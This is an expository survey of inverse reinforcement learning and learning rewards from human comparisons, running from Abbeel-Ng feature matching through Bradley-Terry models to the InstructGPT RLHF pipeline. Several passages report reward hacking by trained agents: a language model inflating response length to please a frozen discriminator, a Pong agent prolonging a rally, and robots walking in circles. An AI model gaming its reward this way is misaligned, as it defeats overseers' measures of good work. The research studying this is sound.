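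Suppose an expert averages 10 clean plates and 0.5 broken ones in an evening, a robot averages 9.8 and 0.6, and there is no discounting. If a clean plate is worth 0.5 and a broken one −0.5, the expert scores 4.75 and the robot 4.6. For any weights whose absolute values add up to no more than 1, the gap between the scores can't exceed about 0.22, the distance between the two pairs of averages. A robot that comes close to the expert on every feature therefore scores close to the expert on any reward that weights those features within this limit.

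The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for the reward weights under which the expert outscores that policy by the most. It trains a new policy to maximise the reward with those weights, then looks for weights under which the expert outscores both policies, and so on. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a negligible lead.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a simulator where a car drives faster than all the other motorway traffic. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced all five. The learned reward gave collisions a weight of −0.08 for the nice style and +0.23 for the nasty one. The weight was +0.01 for a style that kept to the middle lane and was meant to ignore other cars, though indifference to collisions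 would imply a weight of zero. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers the resulting behaviour but not the weights.

That guarantee weakens if the expert cares about something outside the list of features. A robot that matches an expert's totals for clean and broken plates may still put the knives where a child can reach them.

### Allowing for mistakes

Real people make mistakes, and a strict test for optimal behaviour can reject the right reward because of one slip. The usual remedy is the *noisily rational* choice model, also known as the Boltzmann model, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

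P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / the sum of exp(βQ(b)) over all options b

Q(a) is the person's expected return after choosing a, and β measures how reliably they choose the better option. Suppose the expected return is 3 for rinsing a plate before loading it and 2 for loading it dirty. When β is 1, the probability of rinsing is e³ / (e³ + e²), or about 73%. The probability is 50% when β is 0 and over 99% when β is 5.

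*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines prior beliefs about the reward with evidence from an expert's actions to calculate a probability for each possible reward, instead of a single answer. Suppose a program starts by assigning equal probability to three rewards: the one above, its reverse, and zero for both options. It then records a person rinsing three plates in a row. With β at 1, the probability of these actions is 0.73³, or 0.39, under the first reward, 0.02 under the reverse, and 0.125 under zero. Dividing each by their total gives the three rewards probabilities of 73%, 4% and 23%.

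A reward of zero no longer explains the behaviour perfectly, because it predicts that the person will rinse only half the plates. The size of the reward is still uncertain, though, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The program therefore has to assume either the size of the reward or β to estimate the other.

When there are too many possible rewards for a program to score them all, it can sample them instead, as Brown explains. The program starts from one reward and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It always accepts the change if the new reward is more probable, and sometimes accepts it if the new reward is less probable. The rewards it visits most often are the most probable.

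Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were responding to an ambiguity in feature matching. Many policies, and many mixtures of policies, can have the same feature expectations. They proposed choosing the distribution over paths that matches the expert's features and otherwise has the greatest *entropy*, meaning that it spreads probability as evenly as possible. The solution again has an exponential form, but for whole paths:

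P(path) = exp(total reward of the path) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Modelling whole paths can give different probabilities from modelling single actions. "Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. A model of single actions splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model, which models whole paths, gives each route a third.

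The program learns the weights by comparing its predictions with the demonstrations. If drivers average 8 miles of motorway per trip and the model predicts 6, the program raises the weight on motorway miles. Ziebart and colleagues applied this to 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a map with over 300,000 road segments. On new trips, the model's most likely route matched 79% of the distance the drivers travelled, compared with 77% for a model of single actions and 72% for always predicting the fastest route. The improvement over the action model was small but statistically significant.

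### Learning against a discriminator

These methods take a lot of computation in large environments. Feature matching trains a new policy for every guess at the reward, and the maximum-entropy method has to compute Z, a sum over all possible paths. Adversarial methods avoid both by training the reward and the policy together. The best known is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016.

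One network, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability D that a piece of behaviour came from the expert. In a common version, the policy's reward is log D. A clumsy attempt with D = 0.1 earns about −2.3, and a more convincing one with D = 0.5 earns about −0.7. As the policy improves, the discriminator is retrained on the policy's latest attempts to detect any remaining differences from the expert's behaviour.

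If the policy matches the expert perfectly, the discriminator can do no better than chance, so D is 0.5 everywhere and the reward no longer distinguishes good behaviour from bad. GAIL can end with a skilled policy but no useful reward to reuse on a new task. Later methods restrict the form of the discriminator to extract a reusable reward.

### What behaviour leaves undecided

A reward is *identifiable* if enough data of the available kind would distinguish it from all others. More demonstrations reduce sampling error, but they can't distinguish between rewards that predict the same behaviour.

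Potential-based shaping produces an endless supply of such rewards. Cevher, in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general formula:

R′(s, a, s′) = αR(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) − ψ(s)

Here an action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, α is any positive number, and the *potential* ψ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. Suppose a person at the dinner table can either leave the dishes in the sink or scrape them at the bin and then load the dishwasher. Suppose also that α is 1, γ is 0.5, and the potential is 2 at the table, 12 at the bin and 0 once the person has finished.

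| Step | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Table to sink | 4 | 4 + 0 − 2 = 2 |
| Table to bin | 0 | 0 + (0.5 × 12) − 2 = 4 |
| Bin to dishwasher | 10 | 10 + 0 − 12 = −2 |

Under the original reward, the sink has a return of 4 and the dishwasher route has a return of 0 + (0.5 × 10) = 5. After shaping, the returns are 2 and 4 − (0.5 × 2) = 3. Both have fallen by 2, the potential of the table, so the person's best choice is the same. Even a noisily rational person would choose each route as often as before, although the reward for loading the dishwasher has changed from 10 to −2.

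In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward would leave each of several kinds of data unaffected. Optimal behaviour leaves the reward most ambiguous, because it shows which action is best but not by how much. Noisily rational behaviour also shows how much better one action is than another, but even with β and the environment known, it doesn't determine the shaping terms or how the reward for an action divides among its possible outcomes.

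Suppose a kitchen robot throws plates into a rack, and half of them break. A reward of 4 for each surviving plate and 0 for each broken one averages 2 per throw, the same as a flat reward of 2, so an observer can't tell from the robot's behaviour in this kitchen which reward it has. With a softer rack that saves 90% of the plates, the first reward averages 3.6 and the second is still 2. Skalse and colleagues therefore judge how much ambiguity matters by how people will use the reward. It may be harmless if the robot stays in the same kitchen but serious if it moves to another.

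Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raised a deeper problem in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and different pairs of reward and planner can fit it perfectly. Someone who eats cake every evening may like cake and be good at getting what they want. They may also hate cake and always choose what they like least, or they may want nothing and eat cake out of habit.

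Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. The perverse cake-hater differs from the rational cake-lover by only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, and the habit explanation needs no reward. A true account of a person would have to include their biases and lapses, so it may well be more complicated than any of these. They conclude that separating goals from errors takes assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

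### Narrowing the possibilities

The obvious reply is to make those assumptions. People understand one another's goals reasonably well, partly because they assume that others seldom try to fail. The noisily rational model makes a similar assumption, which rules out the perverse cake-hater. But it treats mistakes as random, and many are not. A chess beginner who keeps overlooking the same trap will appear to want to lose the queen. A program could include a model of how beginners think, but its inferences would then depend on that model being right.

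Observing people in several environments can resolve some of the other ambiguities. If the dishwasher is broken and the evening ends at the bin, the sink and the bin score 4 and 0 under the original reward, but 2 and 4 under the shaped reward. Observing one such evening would show which reward is right. But observing more environments doesn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because the perverse cake-hater behaves exactly like the cake-lover in all of them.

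A program can also estimate the whole set of rewards that fit a fixed collection of demonstrations and put off choosing among them, as Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli do in *Offline Inverse RL*. This represents the ambiguity more accurately, but an agent still has to decide what to do when those rewards imply different actions.

Other kinds of data can also help in inferring a reward. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* describes a method that infers preferences from the state in which a person has left a room. If a fragile vase stands intact where someone regularly walks, that person has probably taken care to avoid it. Dust on the vase is much weaker evidence of a preference, since vases gather dust whatever people want. People can also state what they want, correct a robot or compare two results. All of these data require assumptions, such as how closely a statement or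 correction reflects the person's goals, but different kinds of data can expose different mistakes.

### Acting under an uncertain reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that takes its uncertainty about the reward into account when deciding what to do. The paper defines a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows at the start what it is. In ordinary IRL, the person acts as if nobody were learning from them, but in this game they have a reason to teach, perhaps by doing something slowly or pointing out an exception, and the robot has a reason to ask questions.

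Suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that scrubbing a pan has a value of 10 and a 40% chance that it would ruin the coating, which has a value of −20. Scrubbing has an expected value of (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 20) = −2, and leaving the pan alone has a value of 0. If asking first subtracts 1 and always gets a correct answer, its expected value is (0.6 × 10) − 1 = 5, so the robot asks.

This is attractive for safety because the robot's own objective leads it to defer to people. But it defers only while it is uncertain enough about what they want. A robot that is 99% sure scrubbing is right expects a reward of 9.7 from going ahead and 8.9 from asking, so it doesn't ask. If a bad model of the person has made it wrongly confident, it will ruin the pan. The game also assumes that both players can work out a good joint strategy, which is hard to compute even in small problems.

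In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat the reward a designer writes as evidence about the true reward. They model the designer as noisily rational, and so more likely to choose a reward that produces better behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. A robot that takes its reward literally might drive straight across, because the reward doesn't penalise lava. With inverse reward design, the robot accounts for the fact that the designer never saw how the reward would work on lava, so the true reward there could be almost anything. It then gives extra weight to the worse possibilities and goes round. The researchers found that this approach can reduce harmful side effects and reward hacking.

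A robot that avoids everything new will also avoid a harmless new floor. The method also assumes that the robot can recognise lava as new. If the robot mistakes lava for dirt in its camera images, it will not be uncertain about the lava and will have no reason to avoid it.

### Demonstrations for language models

Language models are in one way more convenient for IRL than taxi drivers, because the effect of every action is known. As Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, choosing a token simply adds it to the text. Only the reward is missing. Supervised fine-tuning on written answers is behavioural cloning, so an IRL researcher would ask whether the same answers could also be used to infer a reward.

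*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) tested this with a method called PARED. The method describes each response by eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the proportions of five topics, and the length. A discriminator uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products to estimate whether a response is a demonstration or was generated by the model being trained. As in the adversarial methods, the reward is log D, and training also includes a KL penalty. The discriminator has only 44 weights and a constant, so a person can see what it rewards by reading them.

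The main experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model and 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children. A judge compared each trained model's responses with the original model's on 800 new prompts. The win rates combine both audiences and exclude ties.

| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness directly | 73.8% |
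| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Here, the demonstrations served as the better responses and the model's own as the worse ones. PARED clearly outperformed fine-tuning alone, but its 95% confidence interval overlaps with DPO's. Using helpfulness and harmlessness scores as direct rewards, and pushing both as high as possible, made the fine-tuned model worse, while learning how the same scores typically looked in the demonstrations made it better.

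Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, not from people. The judge was also a language model, so some of the gain may reflect a style that one model produces and another rates highly. Without fine-tuning first, PARED reached only 72.1%. With a base model from Google's Gemma family instead, fine-tuning followed by PARED reached 61.8%, compared with 75.9% for fine-tuning followed by direct rewards.

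PARED also produced a case of reward hacking that the researchers could trace. When they trained the discriminator once and froze it, the discriminator gave positive weights to length. The model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and its win rate fell to 58.1%. Retraining the discriminator during the run kept responses near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, and the model's win rate was 83.7% even with a frozen discriminator.

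Wiliński and colleagues relate PARED to two other methods, RARO (2025) and VARL (2026). RARO trains a model alongside a critic that compares the model's answers with an expert's, so the model can learn from demonstrations on problems where no program can check the answer. VARL uses a program to check answers and adds a discriminator that rewards resemblance to human demonstrations, which makes it harder for the model to earn reward by exploiting the checker.

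### Why RLHF mostly uses judgements

Like IRL, RLHF estimates a reward from human data and then optimises it, but it mostly uses judgements, which take less time to collect than demonstrations. An expert can take an hour to write a careful answer to a medical or legal question, but may need only a few minutes to choose the better of two drafts.

People can also judge behaviour that they could not produce. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a simulated figure running. Ordinary IRL is of little use in such cases, because there is no competent demonstration from which to infer a reward.

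Rankings can also make poor demonstrations more useful. Brown describes T-REX, a method that learns a reward from demonstrations someone has ranked from worst to best. It fits the reward with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one option beats another depends on the difference between their scores. In an Atari driving game, the best of 12 ranked demonstrations scored 84, while an agent trained on the reward learned from them scored 520. Copying the best drive could not have produced that result. The agent improved on it by taking further the changes that the ranking showed made a drive better. Brown warns that this extrapolation can go wrong when the learned function rewards something that merely happened to accompany the better drives.

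## Learning a reward from comparisons

The Atari agent that drove better than its 12 demonstrations learned from a ranking of them, which even a bad driver could have supplied. The case for learning a reward from comparisons rests on three claims: people can judge behaviour more easily than they can demonstrate it, they compare more consistently than they score, and they can compare behaviour that nobody could perform. Experiments support each claim, but demonstrations and scores have sometimes worked as well as comparisons, or better.

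### Judging instead of demonstrating

A comparison takes less effort than a demonstration but usually contains less information. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) presents DITTO, a method that adapts a language model to one person using a few texts written by that person. One of the researchers wrote such texts and also judged 500 pairs of responses from a 7-billion-parameter model. Training on those pairs worked less well than DITTO. The responses were unlike anything the researcher would have written, so choosing between two of them revealed little. Even when the pairs came from a model already fine-tuned on the researcher's texts, 500 were not enough to match DITTO. Only one person took part, so the result is preliminary.

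An agent can also learn from comparisons and demonstrations together. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), adding expert demonstrations to comparisons typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

### Comparing instead of scoring

People use rating scales in different ways. When annotators scored aesthetic quality from 1 to 5 in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one annotator averaged 2.30 and another 3.65. The share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. The annotators agreed more closely when they compared pairs, although those who declared many ties agreed less with the rest. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judged how human-like computer-generated gestures looked. Reliability between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.77 for comparisons and 0.62 for a rating scale.

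*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) describes seven experiments, each with 100 online workers who either scored items or compared them. Orderings derived from the scores usually had more errors than direct comparisons, and scoring typically took longer. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found comparisons faster and more consistent than scoring.

A comparison gives only one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, while a score out of 100 can take many values. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found experimentally that comparisons produced better estimates only when they were accurate enough to make up for carrying less information. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis that comparisons have no provable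 advantage if bias and uncertainty are equally strong in both kinds of data.

Ratings can work as well as comparisons in practice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) trained reward models for language on each kind of data and tested whether they gave the better of two responses a higher reward. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0 and the best trained on comparisons scored 92.7. Training on ratings and then on comparisons raised the score to 93.7. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), White, Wu and colleagues trained agents on ratings of single attempts. A follow-up, *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), argues that people can find it hard to compare two similar attempts.

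Direct comparisons and scores may also measure slightly different things. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) found that direct comparisons differed from orderings derived from scores, most clearly in subjective tasks such as judging taglines.

### Behaviour that nobody can demonstrate

The best-known example of the third claim is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. It is unclear how to write a reward for a backflip, and a person would struggle to demonstrate one by controlling the robot's joints. Christiano and his co-authors instead compared 900 pairs of short clips, which took less than an hour. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes the comparisons as 900 bits of feedback.

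The same method used 800 comparisons to train a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to train an agent in a racing game to stay level with the other cars. In all three cases the researchers gave the feedback themselves and could easily see what counted as success, so the experiments do not show that people can judge behaviour they do not understand.

### The Bradley-Terry model

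In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to turn comparisons into scores. He suggested that an option makes a slightly different impression each time someone considers it, and that the person chooses whichever option makes the stronger impression at that moment. If each option's impressions follow a bell curve around its true score, the option with the higher score wins more often as the gap between the scores grows.

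The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula in 1952. It gives each option a positive strength w, and A beats B with probability

P(A beats B) = w(A) / [w(A) + w(B)]

An option three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three times out of four. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score, w = exp(s), and divide the top and bottom by exp(s(A)), the formula becomes

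P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))]

Only the difference between the scores matters. This is the noisily rational choice model with two options and β equal to 1.

Suppose three cleaned kitchens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The first beats the second with probability 0.73, and the second beats the third with the same probability. The first beats the third with probability 0.88, because the gap is 2. Adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged.

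In practice, a program starts with people's choices and has to find the scores. Its loss for each comparison is

loss = −log P(chosen option beats rejected option)

and training looks for scores that make the total loss as small as possible. If the kitchens with scores of 2 and 1 compete and the person chooses the first, the loss is 0.31. If the person chooses the second, it is 1.31. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly training adjusts the gap, is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. That is 0.27 for the expected choice and 0.73 for the surprising one, so surprises change the scores more.

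When the options are video clips or texts, a neural network calculates the scores. Training adjusts its weights, so the network can also score options that nobody has compared.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

A single choice shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people choose one option over another. If 73 of 100 people choose kitchen A over kitchen B, the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by log(73/27), or about 1. If 99 choose A, the best gap is about 4.6. If all 100 do, a larger gap always lowers the loss.

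How often people choose an option may not reflect how much they care. Suppose 99% of people slightly prefer folded tea towels to unfolded ones, while 60% strongly object to bleach and the rest mildly prefer it. The model learns a reward gap of 4.6 in favour of folding and only 0.4 in favour of avoiding bleach.

If people never made mistakes, their choices would reveal only how they rank outcomes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one with an even chance of 11 or −10. Someone who always chooses the clip with the higher reward prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss. They would make the same choices if a win earned only 9. But the risky action averages 0.5 when a win earns 11 and −0.5 when it earns 9, so these choices can't show whether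 it is worth taking.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can also change what the agent should do. For example, an agent might lose 1 for every step until it reaches a goal, which ends the task. If we add 2 to each reward, the agent gains 1 per step instead and does best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues point out that no comparison can distinguish these two rewards under the usual model. Christiano and his co-authors avoided this problem by removing early endings from their tasks, though they did so because the end of an episode could give the agent a hint about its goal.

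Comparisons also have to connect the options to one another. If people compare kitchens only with kitchens and gardens only with gardens, we cannot tell from their choices how a good kitchen compares with a good garden. Researchers usually ask people to compare two responses to the same prompt, but *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason for this restriction. Responses to different prompts should differ more in quality on average, which makes the better one easier to identify.

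### The 2017 experiments

Several groups had already trained agents on preferences. In 2012 Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli used comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, but a program simulated the human answers. Riad Akrour and co-authors used comparisons of whole attempts, in small problems whose relevant features they had chosen by hand. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER learned a reward from human feedback on simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues extended this approach to deep neural networks. By using short clips, they collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than 10 times as much human time.

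Their system ran three processes at once. The agent tried to maximise the predicted reward, a program sent pairs of clips of its behaviour to a person, and a reward network learned from the person's answers. A clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula was the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps. The researchers also assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious.

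Each clip lasted one or two seconds. Contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm received a short description of the task and chose the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell". They took three to five seconds per comparison on average. Before comparing Atari clips, they played the game for five minutes.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated answers, which always favoured the clip with the higher true reward, they did slightly better. The researchers suggest that the learned reward made learning easier by also giving credit for behaviour that usually comes before a reward. Human answers were usually between half as efficient and just as efficient as simulated ones. On a task with a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than simulated ones, apparently because the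 instructions told people to prefer robots that were standing upright.

The results were more mixed on seven Atari games, where people made 5,500 comparisons per game. Simulated answers matched or nearly matched the true reward in BeamRider and Pong but fell short in Space Invaders and Breakout. Human answers usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never passed the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human answers worked better than the true reward. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but people gave it credit for getting closer. Each result with human answers came from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

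The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using simulated answers.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Collect all comparisons at the start | Poor performance and sometimes bizarre behaviour |
| Compare single frames instead of clips (robots only) | Many more comparisons needed for the same result |
| Choose pairs at random, not where several reward networks disagree | Better in some tasks |
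| Learn from total rewards instead of comparisons | Much worse for robots, no consistent difference on Atari |

When comparisons were collected only at the start of training, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept the same rally going indefinitely. The reward network had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and it never received clips of the agent's new behaviour. Comparisons made during training can correct this kind of mistake.

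The researchers estimated that the human labour for an Atari game would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons much further would save little.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that a program can interpret many kinds of human behaviour with the noisily rational choice model. The program needs to know which options the person had and which robot behaviour each option corresponds to. Jeon and her co-authors call this mapping from options to robot behaviour a *grounding*, and an option's reward is the reward of the behaviour it maps to.

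| What the person does | Options | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The behaviour in each clip |
| Gives a demonstration | Everything they could have demonstrated | The demonstrated behaviour |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned movement, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping there or carrying on as planned |

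Suppose a robot could take three routes, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. A person comparing the two best routes chooses the best with probability 0.73. A person demonstrating a route chooses from all three and picks the best with probability 0.67. If the person were indifferent, these probabilities would be 0.5 and 0.33. Seeing the best route demonstrated therefore doubles the odds of these rewards against indifference, while seeing it win the comparison multiplies those odds by only about 1.5.

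But with a demonstration, the program has to infer which options the person was choosing between. If the person did not know about one of the routes, the program will wrongly treat it as rejected. With a comparison, the program does not have to infer the options because it displayed them.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

The usual model assumes that people compare the total rewards in two clips. Knox and colleagues argue that people are more likely to judge how good the agent's decisions were. Suppose a kitchen robot carrying a plate is five steps from the shelf and gets a reward of −1 for each step. In clip A it takes two steps towards the shelf, and in clip B it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split, but most people would surely prefer A.

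Knox and colleagues replace the total reward with *regret*, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results,

regret = value of the starting position − (rewards in the clip + value of the final position)

The value of a position is the highest return the robot can get from there. The robot starts five steps away, where the value is −5. Clip A ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Clip B ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the difference in regret, gives A a 98% chance of being preferred.

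The two models also differ in how they handle luck. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high total reward, but buying the ticket was a bad decision. A more general version of regret ignores luck and evaluates only the decision. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret would identify a reward with the right optimal policies, even in the cases above where comparisons based on total reward fail.

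To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and usually lost a few points for each move. The final data had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for total reward, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to giving people's actual choices probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%, so regret predicted the choices better, but neither model predicted them well. When the researchers trained on small sets of these comparisons, regret led to near-optimal driving more often than total reward did. Both models always led to near-optimal driving when the sets were large.

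*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar gap in a study with five volunteers. For some pairs of clips, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. They may have been judging decisions, or the "true" reward may not have matched what they wanted.

### Why the usual model still works, and when it may not

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why the usual model can succeed even if people judge by regret. In that case, the program learns a number for how good each decision was and uses it as if it were a reward. In the plate example, a step towards the shelf gets 0 and a step away gets −2. A robot that maximises these numbers still delivers the plate. But small errors can matter. If steps get +0.1 instead of 0, the robot may get a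 higher total by walking in circles than by delivering the plate.

Regret also has a weakness, because it assumes that people understand the environment. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, so they prefer clips in which it moves left. A program that assumes this belief is correct will infer that something valuable is on the left. Marklund and Van Roy instead add the person's own estimate of future reward to the rewards in the clip. The program learns this estimate separately, so a mistaken belief does not have to distort the reward it learns.

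*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* examines what happens if people choose this way but the program uses the usual model. If people compare single steps by where they lead, and the learned reward depends only on the agent's position, the program learns the value of each position as if it were a reward. The robot could then stand with its plate next to the shelf forever, much as the Hungry-Thirsty agent stayed by the water. The numbers in the 2023 analysis would avoid this problem, because they apply to decisions and would penalise standing still.

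Changing how people answer can reduce the mismatch. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people to judge by either total reward or regret. In the delivery game, both kinds of training made people's choices fit the intended model better. When people moved to a different game, only training in total reward had a significant effect, perhaps because calculating regret was tiring. Without training, people's choices were already closer to regret than to total reward.

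The wording of the question can also affect people's choices. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people slightly but significantly towards total reward, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. Each group had only nine people. The 2017 contractors had received guidance similar to the first question, to judge only what they saw happen in the clip.

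Other researchers have changed the model or the clips. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model that falls between total reward and regret. This model accounts for future reward while making fewer assumptions about what people know. The experiments in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compare whole attempts, which avoids much of the problem but makes it harder to tell which steps were good.

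Comparing whole attempts is already normal for language models. Two complete responses to the same prompt start from the same text and leave nothing unfinished, so total reward and regret predict the same choice. Their predictions can differ again when people compare parts of a long conversation or an unfinished task.

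## How the RLHF pipeline turns comparisons into a trained model

Lambert divides RLHF into three steps: fine-tune a language model to follow instructions, train a reward model on preferences, and optimise the language model to score well on the reward model. The preferences come from people comparing complete responses to the same prompts. Someone must first supply those responses and a starting model good enough to improve. Each of the three steps depends on assumptions that can fail separately.

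### From summaries to instructions

OpenAI first made the full pipeline work well on summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries, and collected 64,832 comparisons. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the writers' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the writers' summaries, the figure was 43%.

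The trained models wrote longer summaries, which explained part of their advantage. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time. The comparisons took thousands of labelling hours, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so their experiment does not show whether comparisons were the best use of the labellers' time.

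InstructGPT extended the method to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers made. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The researchers used 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning, 33,000 to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, which needed no human labels. Labellers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good responses.

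These figures measure the whole pipeline. Fine-tuning on demonstrations had already improved on GPT-3, and reinforcement learning then improved on the fine-tuned model.

### Demonstrations and sampled responses

Supervised fine-tuning gives reinforcement learning a starting model that at least sometimes responds well. Ouyang and colleagues found that after one pass through the demonstrations, their model began to get worse at predicting new ones. But further passes raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, so they made 16 in all. Evidently, a model's accuracy in predicting the exact words of a demonstration is a poor guide to the quality of its responses.

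The fine-tuned model then writes several responses to each prompt for people to compare. Stiennon and colleagues mixed summaries from the current policy, the starting policy, the Reddit authors and other sources. For InstructGPT, most of the responses came from fine-tuned models and some from models already trained with reinforcement learning. The designer assumes that these responses resemble the ones the policy will write later. If every response that people compare is polite, the designer can't learn from their choices how much they dislike rudeness.

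### Collecting the comparisons

The instructions to labellers determine much of what the reward model learns. In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers approved of summaries the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their labellers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. These labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. This guidance made the data more consistent, but it also meant that the reward model learned the researchers' idea of a good summary.

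Labellers also need instructions on which criteria to prioritise when criteria conflict. When a user asked InstructGPT for something potentially harmful, the labellers who produced the training data put helpfulness first. In the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since these were what the researchers really cared about. The reward model had therefore been trained on a priority that the researchers did not fully share. The researchers left the harder question of when a model should refuse to later work.

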